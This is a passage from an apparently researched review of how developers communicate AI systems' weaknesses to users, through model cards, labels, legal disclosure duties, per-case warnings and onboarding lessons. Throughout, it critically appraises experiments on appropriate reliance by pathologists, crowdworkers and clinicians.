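Even an accurate description may omit what a professional needs. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted the reasons for each prediction, but they also asked at the outset for the system's known strengths and limitations, its design objective, and what the researchers call its subjective point of view, meaning the medical standards behind its judgements. They compared this to knowing a colleague well enough to interpret a second opinion. A doctor who knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely, for example, can take that into account.

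In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe how the developers tried to supply this information. Pathologists could not use precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier's accuracy, to decide how to work with the AI, partly because they did not know their own accuracy on each type of case. Comparing the AI's accuracy with that of pathologists in general did not solve the problem either.

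The pathologists found information more useful when it started from their own first impression. A doctor who thinks a tumour belongs to grade group 2 wants to know how likely she is to be overstating its severity, and how likely the AI is to do the same. Comparisons with unaided pathologists had shown that the AI was particularly good at separating grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. The developers therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's suggestion carefully when it chose group 1, to avoid grading the cancer too high.

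This advice meets all three of Cabrera and colleagues' rules. It suggests a specific answer, it is short enough to remember, and it concerns an error that matters to patients. It also does not require the doctor to recognise a type of tissue she may already be misjudging, because she only has to notice her own doubt and the AI's answer.

Pathologists also asked about categories that the developers had never measured, such as crushed tissue. The developers had labelled their data only by cancer grade because having experts add more labels was expensive. They had more labels added later, when the model had stopped improving and they needed to find its typical errors. The new labels helped them improve the model and tell users about its limits. Individual engineers also knew things about the AI that had not been written down. For instance, it might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other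 half as healthy, an error that no pathologist would make. Cai and colleagues recommend warning users of such oddities so that they do not lose trust in an otherwise reliable system.

Twenty pathologists received the finished material as slides before an eight-week experiment, then a short summary each week. In a survey afterwards, they rated the advice about grade groups 1 and 2 as the most useful part, and Cai and colleagues report that the material shaped how the pathologists worked with the AI. This is some evidence that professionals read such documents and try to apply them. The pathologists were also more accurate with the AI than without it, but because all of them had the slides, the experiment cannot show how much the slides contributed.

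### Cards and labels

Developers publish this kind of information in several formats. The best known is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019. It is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, how its developers tested it, and how its performance differs between groups and conditions. Model cards are also meant for other developers and policymakers, so much of their content does little to help a user decide whether to accept a particular answer.

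Mozannar and colleagues adapted the format into a Human-AI card, drawing on *Hello AI*. It describes the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and objective, and adds the average accuracy of people on the same task. The card for their traffic-light detector, which worked on blurred photographs, included these figures:

| Entry on the card | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI, average | 78% |
| People, average | 72% |
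| AI, more than five traffic lights in the image | 90% |
| AI, one to four traffic lights | 62% |
| AI, no traffic lights | 86% |
| AI, no cars | 83% |
| AI, daytime or overcast weather | 75% |
| AI, few pedestrians | 76% |

The entry for one to four lights reveals the largest weakness but is hard to use. The user's task is to decide whether the image contains a traffic light at all, and she would not need the AI if she could already tell that it contained between one and four.

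The same results would be more useful to her if they were grouped by the AI's answer, which she can see. Suppose that half of the images have no lights, 40% have one to four and 10% have more than five. Given the accuracy figures on the card, the AI would be right on 83% of the images where it reports a light but on only 73% of those where it reports none. A driver could act on a statement like "When the AI finds no light, look again, because it misses one in about a quarter of these images."

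Other entries probably do not belong on the card. The figures for daytime and for few pedestrians are within three percentage points of the average. Mozannar and colleagues included a category if its error rate differed from the average by a statistically significant amount (*p* ≤ 0.05). In a large set of images, a difference can meet that threshold and still be too small to affect anyone's decision, so it would not be significant in Cabrera and colleagues' sense. Mozannar and colleagues also tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests. They acknowledge that a rigorous analysis would make the correction, but say that many of the results might then no longer be statistically significant. The card also omits people's accuracy in each category, which a user would need in order to judge whether she could do better than the AI.

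Nobody knows how much the card helped, because every participant in the experiments saw it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited even those who received no further training. But on the road images, people who had the card and the AI's advice but no further training were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for people working without the AI. The card alone was evidently not enough to make the AI's advice useful to them.

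A team at Duke University developed a one-page label called "Model Facts" for clinicians who use model predictions. The label's designers describe their work in the American College of Radiology's *AI Transparency*. When they began in the summer of 2019, they could find no comparable label for any healthcare AI tool outside medical-device regulation. The label has sections for a summary, the mechanism, validation and performance, uses and directions, warnings, and other information. The first label described Sepsis Watch, a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The separate sections for directions and warnings suit a busy clinician better than a table of results because they leave room to explain when not to use a prediction. Some physicians still wanted more than the label offered.

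The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), a template for the label, also has fields for when to update the model, how to monitor its performance and fairness after introduction, and who tested it externally. These fields should help keep the label's figures current. However, the template lets the developer choose which types of patient to report on, so a completed label may still give only average performance.

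### Legal duties

The law will require some developers to disclose their systems' limits. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's expected accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance on specific groups of people. A weakness on crushed tissue would fall under the circumstances that affect accuracy.

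The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Completeness can conflict with the advice to keep descriptions few and simple, so a provider may need both a short warning for daily use and a full document. Article 13 also addresses the *deployer*, the organisation or professional using the system. In a company, that may not be the employee who sees each recommendation. Article 14 is more relevant to that employee because it requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.

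None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

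The US health department's 2024 HTI-1 rule covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified health-record software. Developers must give users access to information about each tool, including its known limitations and the situations or patients that call for caution. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* presents a label designed to meet this rule. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement, so developers should check whether it still applies.

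A separate American law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempts from medical device regulation some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This concerns explanations of single recommendations, not descriptions of how the software behaves.

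## Showing a system's record beside each case

A model card or a set of instructions helps only if the user remembers it when she needs it and recognises that it covers the case in front of her. An interface can remove the need for both by checking each new case against the AI's known weak categories and, when it finds a match, showing the AI's record on that category next to the AI's answer. The user then only has to decide what to do in light of that record.

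Some categories are easy to detect. A few lines of code can count the words or exclamation marks in a hotel review. Photographs are harder, because software that could reliably recognise a red-headed woodpecker would not need a warning about confusing it with another species. The interface can instead show a warning whenever the AI's answer is one of the two species it mixes up.

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists the AI's confidence in its result for one patient and its performance on a relevant group of patients as separate items an interface can display. Two experiments have tested how showing group performance affects people's decisions. Cabrera and colleagues showed it only for categories where the AI performed poorly, while Behzad and colleagues showed it for every case.

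### Warnings on weak categories only

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person worked on hotel reviews, satellite photographs or bird photographs, with ten possible classes for each kind of photograph. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answer, and 25 saw the answer plus a warning on ten of the thirty cases. Examples of the warnings were "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" and, for photographs, a statement that the model confuses two particular classes 80% of the time. The researchers later excluded 16 participants who failed an attention check or scored below 10%.

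The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could fix how often it erred. It was right on 95% of the twenty ordinary cases. The other ten came from two weak categories, five from each:

| Task | Category with 40% accuracy | Category with 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite photographs | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
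| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Overall, the AI was right on 73.3% of the cases, but the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. They wanted to simulate an AI people would find worth using, and a session with a true accuracy of 90% and enough weak cases would have been too long. They argue that this should not affect the comparison between plain advice and advice with warnings, since both groups heard the same figure. But only the group with warnings saw anything that partly corrected the figure, so some of the warnings' benefit may have come from correcting a false claim that a real developer would not make.

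On the hotel reviews, people with warnings were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, who scored 56%. They were still less accurate than the AI. On the birds, people with warnings were about 8 points more accurate than people working alone, a barely statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.048). They were also more accurate on average than the AI alone. On the satellite photographs, neither plain advice nor warnings made a significant difference to overall accuracy. People working alone already scored about 90%, and those with plain advice noticed the AI's errors without a warning.

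People with warnings were not significantly more accurate overall than people with plain advice in any task. This comparison is more useful to a developer who has already decided to provide an AI and is considering adding warnings. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The confidence intervals for the reviews and the birds extend about 8 points on either side of the estimate, so a true gain of 5 points over plain advice would probably not have been significant.

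The clearest benefit over plain advice was on the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse, apparently because they trusted it. Those who also saw the warning did significantly better than the answer-only group. The warning seems to have undone the harm from the AI's advice, but nothing suggests that it made people better than they were on their own. The woodpecker result (*p* = 0.002) is unlikely to be due to chance, even with six weak categories across the three tasks.

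The warning about wrens had no significant effect. It was weaker than the warning about woodpeckers, since the AI was wrong on 60% of the wrens but 80% of the woodpeckers. Each participant also saw only five wrens, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

The warnings on hotel reviews did not help people correct errors either, probably because, as Cabrera and colleagues say, people did not know whether to override the AI. Unaided people were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. Someone who sees that the AI is 20% accurate on a review may reread the text, find nothing decisive, and keep the AI's answer. In the woodpecker task, by contrast, people who saw a warning went back to a judgement they were able to make themselves.

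The warnings did not affect people's ratings of how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it, or how likely they were to use it again. The researchers had expected all three to rise. Developers who worry that admitting a weakness will put users off can be reassured that the ratings did not fall.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people deal with wrong answers from AI. They say the experiment improved error checking and appropriate reliance "across three domains". This overstates the result, because the warnings improved error correction in only one of six weak categories. They find information about where an AI tends to fail more promising than general reminders that it can make mistakes, but they call the evidence across the field limited.

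### Greater reliance on cases without a warning

Nearly all of the improvement came from reviews that carried no warning, on which people saw the same screen as those given plain advice. On these twenty ordinary hotel reviews, people who saw warnings on other reviews were about 20.5 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, or 4.1 more right answers each. Their gain over all thirty reviews was about 4.2 right answers.

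Cabrera and colleagues conclude that warnings about some cases made people rely more on the AI for the rest. The averages in all three tasks fit this conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than for the overall gain. On the ordinary reviews, people with plain advice were about 13.5 points more accurate than people working alone, and people with warnings were about 7 points more accurate than those with plain advice. On the satellite photographs, the difference between warnings and plain advice was about one point. None of the differences between warnings and plain advice was statistically significant.

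The researchers had not predicted the effect. They suggest that an AI whose errors fall into a few well-defined groups seems more dependable than one whose errors have no visible pattern. They cite earlier findings that people lose trust in an AI when its output keeps violating their expectations. A person who sees only the AI's advice and catches it confusing two woodpeckers may start to doubt it on ducks too. If she has seen a warning about woodpeckers, she can attribute the error to a known problem and keep following the AI on other birds.

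People may also have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer was safe. If the AI is 90% accurate overall and does badly on some categories, it must be more than 90% accurate on the others. In this experiment, that inference led to the right behaviour, which was to rely more on the AI. Relying more on an AI can be worthwhile even when it is much less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right on 75% of trials, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

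The inference is dangerous if developers have missed a weak category. Suppose that, among the cases without warnings, the AI is only 20% accurate on those in the missed category and 95% accurate on the others. A user who is 56% accurate on her own loses 36 percentage points of accuracy by following the AI in the missed category and gains 39 points by following it on the other cases. Relying on the AI more helps her unless the missed category makes up more than about half of the cases without warnings. An expert who is 90% accurate loses 70 points in the missed category and gains only 5 on the other cases. Relying on the AI more harms her if the missed category makes up more than one in fifteen of the cases without warnings. Developers who write warnings for experts therefore need to search for weak categories much more thoroughly, or at least mark the cases they have not tested.

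People also needed time to make use of the warnings. At the start of the hotel-review task, those with warnings were about as accurate as those with plain advice. Their accuracy then rose by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or some 18 points over the session. In the bird task, they were ahead from the beginning and improved half as fast. The researchers had not planned these analyses, so the results are only suggestive. But if even well-timed warnings take practice to use, a session of thirty cases may understate their eventual benefit.

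### A figure on every case

Behzad and colleagues showed a figure every time, so users never had to interpret a missing warning. They recruited 272 Americans through the research platform Prolific to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants saw a table listing details such as each person's age, education, job type and working hours. After ten practice cases, they answered forty for a bonus of up to $4, and after every answer they learned whether it was right.

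One group worked without AI. The other four saw the answer of an AI classifier that was right on 80% of the cases. One of these four groups also saw how accurate the AI was "for similar individuals", a figure taken from the researchers' decision tree for predicting the AI's mistakes. The interface did not explain what made the individuals similar. A participant might see that the AI was 82.5% accurate for people like a divorced 58-year-old local government employee, but not whether his age, job or working hours had placed him in that group. The figure could help the participant with that case, but it gave her no description of the group to remember.

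| What participants saw | Mean score | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | 31.2 |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 31.6 |
| AI's answer, after learning that it was 80% accurate | 79.6% | 31.8 |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 32.6 |
| AI's answer and its confidence score | 82.5% | 33.0 |

People shown the confidence score and people shown the accuracy figure both did significantly better than people without AI. They also did slightly better on average than the AI alone, which got 32 right, though Behzad and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

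The comparison with people working alone has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so its members may have differed in other ways. A test of all five groups together also falls just short of significance. The comparison with people who saw only the AI's answer is fairer because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. Scores were 3.5 points higher with the confidence score than with the answer alone, and 2.5 points higher with the accuracy figure. Given how much individual scores varied, a difference between two groups would have to be about 3.4 points to be significant. By this rough calculation, the difference for the confidence score is barely significant and the difference for the accuracy figure is not.

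The researchers used the AI's eight errors to test how closely people followed the figures. They chose four errors for which the confidence score and the accuracy figure were both above 80%, so that the display misled people. For the other four, both figures were below 80%, which gave people some warning. The researchers compared how often people followed the AI when they saw the figures and when they saw only its answer.

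- When the AI was wrong but the figure was high, people followed it more. The odds of following it, meaning the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, were 2.8 times as high with a confidence score and 1.9 times as high with an accuracy figure.
- When the AI was wrong and the figure was low, people followed it less. The odds fell by 39% with a confidence score and by 45% with an accuracy figure.
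- When the AI was right, the odds roughly doubled with either figure.

If people who saw only the answer followed wrong answers 80% of the time, these odds would put the rate at 92% with a high confidence score and 71% with a low one. With the accuracy figure, the rates would be 88% and 69%. The harm from high figures nearly cancelled out the benefit from low ones, and neither group was significantly less likely overall to follow wrong advice than people who saw only the answer. Most of their improvement therefore came from following right answers more often. In the hotel review task, too, people gained mainly by relying on the AI where it performed well.

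A high accuracy figure can be correct even when it appears next to a wrong answer. If the AI is right on 90% of similar people, it is still wrong on one in ten of them, and each of those errors will appear beside the high figure. This experiment was designed so that half of the AI's errors, four in all, appeared beside a high figure. A user who followed the AI whenever the figure was high would make those four errors and could score at most 90%, however well she judged the other cases. In ordinary use, the share of errors with a high figure depends on how well the categories separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

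### Category record or confidence score

The experiment by Behzad and colleagues gives no reason to prefer either the accuracy figure or the confidence score. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people judge slightly better when to trust the AI, because people who saw it were a little less likely to follow wrong answers. But that difference was not significant, and neither was the one-point advantage in final accuracy for people who saw the confidence score.

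The researchers selected cases on which the confidence score and the accuracy figure agreed. Whenever the confidence score was above 80%, so was the accuracy figure. This made the conditions comparable, but it removed the cases on which a category record could correct a misleading confidence score, or the reverse. The experiment therefore compared two ways of presenting much the same signal. Cabrera and colleagues did not test confidence scores at all. A direct test would need cases on which the two figures conflict.

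Whether the confidence score or the category record is more informative depends on the system. Suppose an AI is 50% accurate on night-time photographs, but its confidence is usually high when it is right and low when it is wrong. The score then helps the user judge which of these photographs the AI got right, while the record is 50% for all of them. If the AI is instead 85% confident on every night-time photograph, the score is useless for that category, and the record is the user's only warning. Developers can check this before they design the display by comparing average confidence with accuracy in each category. Where the two are close, the record adds little to the score.

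Where the score and the record differ, developers could also correct the score, so that it falls to 50% on night-time photographs. The user would then have one reliable number instead of two that conflict. But she would not learn that the system does badly on night-time photographs, so she could not plan around it, for example by taking her photographs during the day.

Research gives little reason to expect large gains from showing confidence scores alone. Raees and Papangelis include displays of the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites earlier research that found no evidence that confidence scores make people's AI-assisted predictions more accurate. It also proposes that when people believe an AI is very accurate overall, they use its confidence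 as a tiebreaker in deciding whether to follow it.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested a more detailed confidence score, the AI's probability for each possible answer. On visual puzzles with a missing panel, people who saw the probabilities scored 60.5%, the highest average of any group but not significantly different from the other groups with AI help. On questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, and people who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. The probabilities seem to have made people doubt the AI in general. People who saw them corrected 35% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% in the answer-only group, but accepted only 55% of its right ones, compared with 62.5%. With only twenty people in each group, these results are imprecise.

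The visual puzzle results also suggest that people used only part of the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the responses of the group that saw them. The rule used the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the participant's answer otherwise. This would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the participants scored. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles. Still, the result suggests that software could sometimes choose between the two answers better than the person reading the probabilities.

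### Tests with professionals

No one appears to have repeated either experiment with professionals. Nearly all participants in related research are also laypeople, including those in 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Cabrera and colleagues expect that experts may notice an AI's failures more often without help, or that warnings may influence them less. People may also act more cautiously when a mistake has serious consequences, as it does for a radiologist classifying tumours.

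*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested an exercise meant to adjust physicians' trust in an AI. Physicians read patients' medical histories along with possible diagnoses from the AI, and some also did the exercise. It did not make their diagnoses more accurate, and those who did it overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. One explanation the researchers offer is that nothing on the screen warned physicians when they were trusting the AI too much. A category record might provide such a warning, but the experiment did not test one.

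The closest recent experiment with professionals also left out the AI's record for each category. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to judge the cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and basic patient information. One to two weeks later, the clinicians saw the same cases again, with their first answers and a card showing an AI's suggested category, a short rationale, and how far its separate analyses of the patient's recordings agreed.

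The clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, well below the AI's own 72% on the full set of test patients. Some of the gain may have come from considering the cases a second time. Their accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, so the level of agreement shown on the card did not keep them from adopting wrong answers. Hou and colleagues describe that level as a sign of how stable the AI's answer was, not as the probability that it was right.

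The share of patients whose disease the AI recognised ranged from 53% for functional dysphonia, a voice disorder without a visible cause, to 86% for spasmodic dysphonia, in which the voice box muscles go into spasm. A clinician does not yet know which disease the patient has, so, as with the traffic-light card, a record for each answer the AI gives would be easier to use than these figures. In the test set, the AI suggested a precancerous or malignant lesion for about 50 patients, and 26 of them had one, so the card could have listed this suggestion as right about half the time.

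That figure would soon have been out of date. Hou and colleagues also ran the unchanged AI on patients who came to the same clinic between April and August 2026. It suggested a precancerous or malignant lesion for about 32 of them, and 24 had one, so the suggestion was now right 75% of the time. The figure for spasmodic dysphonia changed even more, from six of seven patients recognised in the test set to two of six in the later group. With so few patients, this may be chance, but a clinician who read "86%" on the card could not tell that it came from seven people. The card should show the number of cases along with the percentage.

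Updating the record during use would help in some settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on people and AI answering questions together, recommends showing where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject as the work goes on, not only a fixed summary prepared beforehand. A voice clinic could do this because a later examination of the larynx shows whether the AI was right. But the clinic recorded only about one eligible patient with spasmodic dysphonia a month. Estimating an accuracy of around 80% to within ten points either way takes about sixty patients, or five years at that rate, and the developers would probably have replaced the AI by then.

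## Teaching users the weak spots before they start

A warning beside each case works only if software can recognise the weak category and the developer controls the screen. Otherwise, users have to learn the weak spots during *onboarding*, the instruction and practice they receive before working with a system. A user who has learned that a program confuses two woodpecker species can apply this wherever she uses the program, but she has to remember it and notice when it applies.

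### Operators who knew when a tool was weak

Human-factors researchers tried this kind of instruction on air traffic control tools long before AI advice became common. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had controllers use an automated tool to look for conflicts between aircraft in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group heard about this weakness beforehand.

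These controllers rightly trusted the tool less in free flight, but overall they performed no better than the others. They detected more of the real conflicts but also reported more false ones. The instruction seems to have made them more willing to report a conflict without making them better at telling real conflicts from false ones. They also said they were generally more inclined to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually the right thing to do.

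A later experiment found a benefit, but only when people were busy. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, asked 16 volunteers at a US Federal Aviation Administration research centre, none of whom had done such work before, to reroute flights around storms. In each scenario they had four minutes to find new routes for five aircraft while also answering messages and reporting congestion elsewhere. Routes scored more points for better weather, less traffic and less delay. In most scenarios a tool recommended one or three of the six open routes.

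The tool used one of two algorithms. One gave good recommendations for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights, so a participant had to know both the algorithm and the direction to tell when the tool was reliable. Half of the participants learned this rule from three extra slides and received a printed reminder. The rest heard only that the tool's reliability would vary.

The two groups scored about the same when there were few side tasks, but the taught group did significantly better when there were many (*p* = 0.010). Across all the scenarios with recommendations, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.089). Woroch and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare could compare the routes themselves, while busy people gained from knowing when they could skip the comparison. The taught participants also reported relying on the tool more when it was reliable, whereas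 the others relied on it about equally throughout. With eight people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Because of the printed reminder, the experiment also did not test whether people can remember such a rule.

Woroch and colleagues chose to describe the tool's reliability in words instead of percentages. They cite a laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants learned how often an automated aid was right and then agreed with it about that often. If an aid is right 80% of the time on a two-choice task, a user who agrees with it on a random 80% of cases will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one who always agrees will be right 80% of the time. A lesson that gives a percentage therefore also needs to explain how to use it.

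Telling people why a tool errs can have a different effect from telling them where it errs. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students search slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. If the reason is that a shadow can look like a person, knowing this makes an error easier to forgive, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt when most slides contain shadows.

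In all three experiments, people who knew more about a tool's weaknesses relied on it more in general, or said they did. Cabrera and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in reviews that carried no warning, so a weak spot the developers have missed is as dangerous when users are taught about weaknesses in lessons as when they are warned on the screen.

### From examples to lessons

An air traffic instructor can state in one sentence that a tool does worse when aircraft leave their flight plans. Many AI systems have no pattern that simple, or none that their developers have described. In 2022, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag therefore tried to let people find the patterns themselves by studying examples and writing their own rules. The task was to answer questions about passages of text. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew the true patterns.

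Mozannar and colleagues report that the exercise improved performance by 5%, even though half of the participants described the patterns incorrectly. The other half did better, but their correct descriptions may not have been the reason, since people who spot patterns quickly may also be good at answering questions.

In the newer lessons, the program IntegrAI supplies the rules. Before the lessons begin, the user practises the task and reads the card with the AI's accuracy on various categories. Each lesson then covers one region:

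1. The user tries a case from the region. She sees the AI's answer and can choose to use it.
2. She learns whether her answer was right and whether the AI's was.
3. She learns that the case belongs to a larger group. She sees a description of the group, how accurate people and the AI are on it, whether to use or ignore the AI there, and a gallery of other cases from the group.

At the end, the user repeats every lesson where she gave a wrong answer, much as language-learning apps bring back missed vocabulary. The gallery reflects psychological research suggesting that people judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. If so, a user may learn something from the pictures that she wouldn't learn from the written description.

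The software can also repeat the lesson during later work. When a new case falls within a taught region, the software shows the AI's answer alongside the region's description and the instruction to use or ignore the AI. These *recommendations* resemble the on-screen warnings that Cabrera and colleagues tested, but they give the user an instruction instead of the AI's accuracy.

### Results on traffic lights

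Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks with paid participants from Prolific. In the first, people looked at blurred road photographs and decided whether each contained a traffic light. The AI gave its answer and a confidence score, and drew a box around any light it had found. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5, which added a one-sentence explanation to each answer. Each condition had about 50 participants, who judged 20 photographs or answered 15 questions.

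| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI's answers, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with recommendations but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| The same, after practice with feedback only | 80.4% | Not tested |

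On the photographs, lessons raised joint accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more right answer in 20. This was the only significant difference between any group and untaught AI users after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.042). The reported margins of error suggest the true gain could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 9 points. People who took the lessons also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 7.8.

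It is less clear that the rules about regions produced this gain. The group in the last row of the table also tried examples and learned whether they and the AI were right, but saw no description, instruction or gallery, and a different program, Domino, chose their examples. The fair comparison is between the two taught groups, which differ by only 2.2 points. By a rough calculation, the difference would have to be nearly 4 points to be significant. Mozannar and colleagues point out instead that the Domino group's gain was not significant, and take this as a sign that the lessons did more than familiarise people with the task.

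The written descriptions also give reason for doubt, because nobody could use them to tell which photographs the AI handles well and which it handles badly. Mozannar's group published all ten, and a photograph of a busy city street by day in clear weather would fit nine of them. One reads "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which excludes almost nothing. Seven mention traffic lights, although the user's task is to decide whether the photograph contains one.

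The data may be part of the explanation. Mozannar and colleagues had recorded people's decisions with and without the AI for only 400 photographs. They used these decisions to train models that predicted how people would have behaved on the rest of the images, then searched for regions in the predictions. The program also wrote its descriptions using an earlier prompt, which the researchers later improved.

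Participants may instead have learned a more general lesson, to use the AI when they were unsure. The interface had a button for using the AI's answer, which people were to press only if the AI had helped them. Taught participants pressed it on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for untaught participants. When asked afterwards how they had decided, taught participants tended to say they turned to the AI when they were unsure, especially if the view was poor or the objects were far away. Untaught participants more often described relying on their own judgement. These are informal summaries written by a language model, but they are consistent with how often each group pressed the button. If people can tell which photographs they find hard, and the AI does better than they do on those, they can gain from its advice without knowing its weak categories.

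A better-controlled trial could separate these explanations by giving one group the IntegrAI lessons and another the same examples, feedback and galleries without the descriptions. If the two groups performed equally well, developers could drop the descriptions.

### Results on exam questions

On the MMLU questions, people with lessons scored 0.6 points lower than people without. The margin of error is nearly 5 points either way, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. The regions were much easier to recognise than those in the photographs, with descriptions such as questions "related to psychology and neuroscience", questions about marketing, and mathematical questions that call for calculation. Yet these lessons had no measurable effect, while a gain accompanied the photograph lessons, whose descriptions were nearly useless. This is hard to explain if the descriptions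 matter most.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the failure. People alone were about 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so there were probably few subjects on which they were better off relying on their own judgement. GPT-3.5's explanations also revealed some of its errors, for example when the model wrote that the question did not contain enough information to answer. Such an explanation warns the user about a specific question, which is more precise than a rule about the whole subject.

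Stringham and colleagues suspect that poor descriptions explain the result, since IntegrAI did poorly when they tested whether it could recover known failure patterns. Poor wording may have contributed, but it can hardly be the only cause, because several regions in the MMLU trial correspond closely to named school subjects.

People who saw the recommendations without the lessons scored 5.2 points lower on the MMLU questions than people who saw only the AI's answer and explanation, and took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues describe this as a weakly significant negative effect, but after correction it is not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.101). On the photographs, people who saw the same kind of recommendation scored 4.2 points higher, which was not significant either (*p* = 0.206). Together, the two results give little support to the claim that telling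 people what to do without training them does harm.

Adding recommendations to lessons did not help on either task. On the photographs, participants who had taken the lessons pressed the button for the AI's answer 66.5% of the time with recommendations and 25.5% without. Their accuracy was 79.9% with recommendations and 82.6% without. People who saw recommendations but had taken no lessons pressed the button on only 21.4% of photographs. The lessons may have taught people to obey the recommendations, or one of these figures may be a mistake. The researchers do not comment on the difference.

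### A second test of the same lessons

Stringham and colleagues thought the MMLU lessons might have worked in a way that joint accuracy did not show. They repeated the teaching part of the trial with the same questions and descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but changed what they measured. Participants read each question and, instead of answering it, said whether they would use the AI for it, would not use it, or were uncertain, and gave their reasons. Then they took the lessons and went through the same 20 questions again in a different order.

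Of the 20 participants, 18 became better at anticipating when GPT-3.5 would fail. A paired *t*-test, which compares each person's results before and after the lessons, gave *p* = 0.0009. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.88, conventionally considered large. The reported *p*-value implies that the researchers divided the average gain by the spread of individual gains. Comparisons between separate groups usually divide by the spread of scores instead, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, while the others gained 11. Even after the lessons, some people's accuracy was as low as 25%.

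The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much people would have improved by thinking about the same questions twice. The participants were also unusual. In a pilot with six crowdworkers, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the instructions, and rewriting the instructions did not solve the problem. Stringham and colleagues then recruited from their own network of doctoral students in language processing and their friends. These participants probably read instructions more carefully than the average chatbot user and may have wanted the experiment to succeed.

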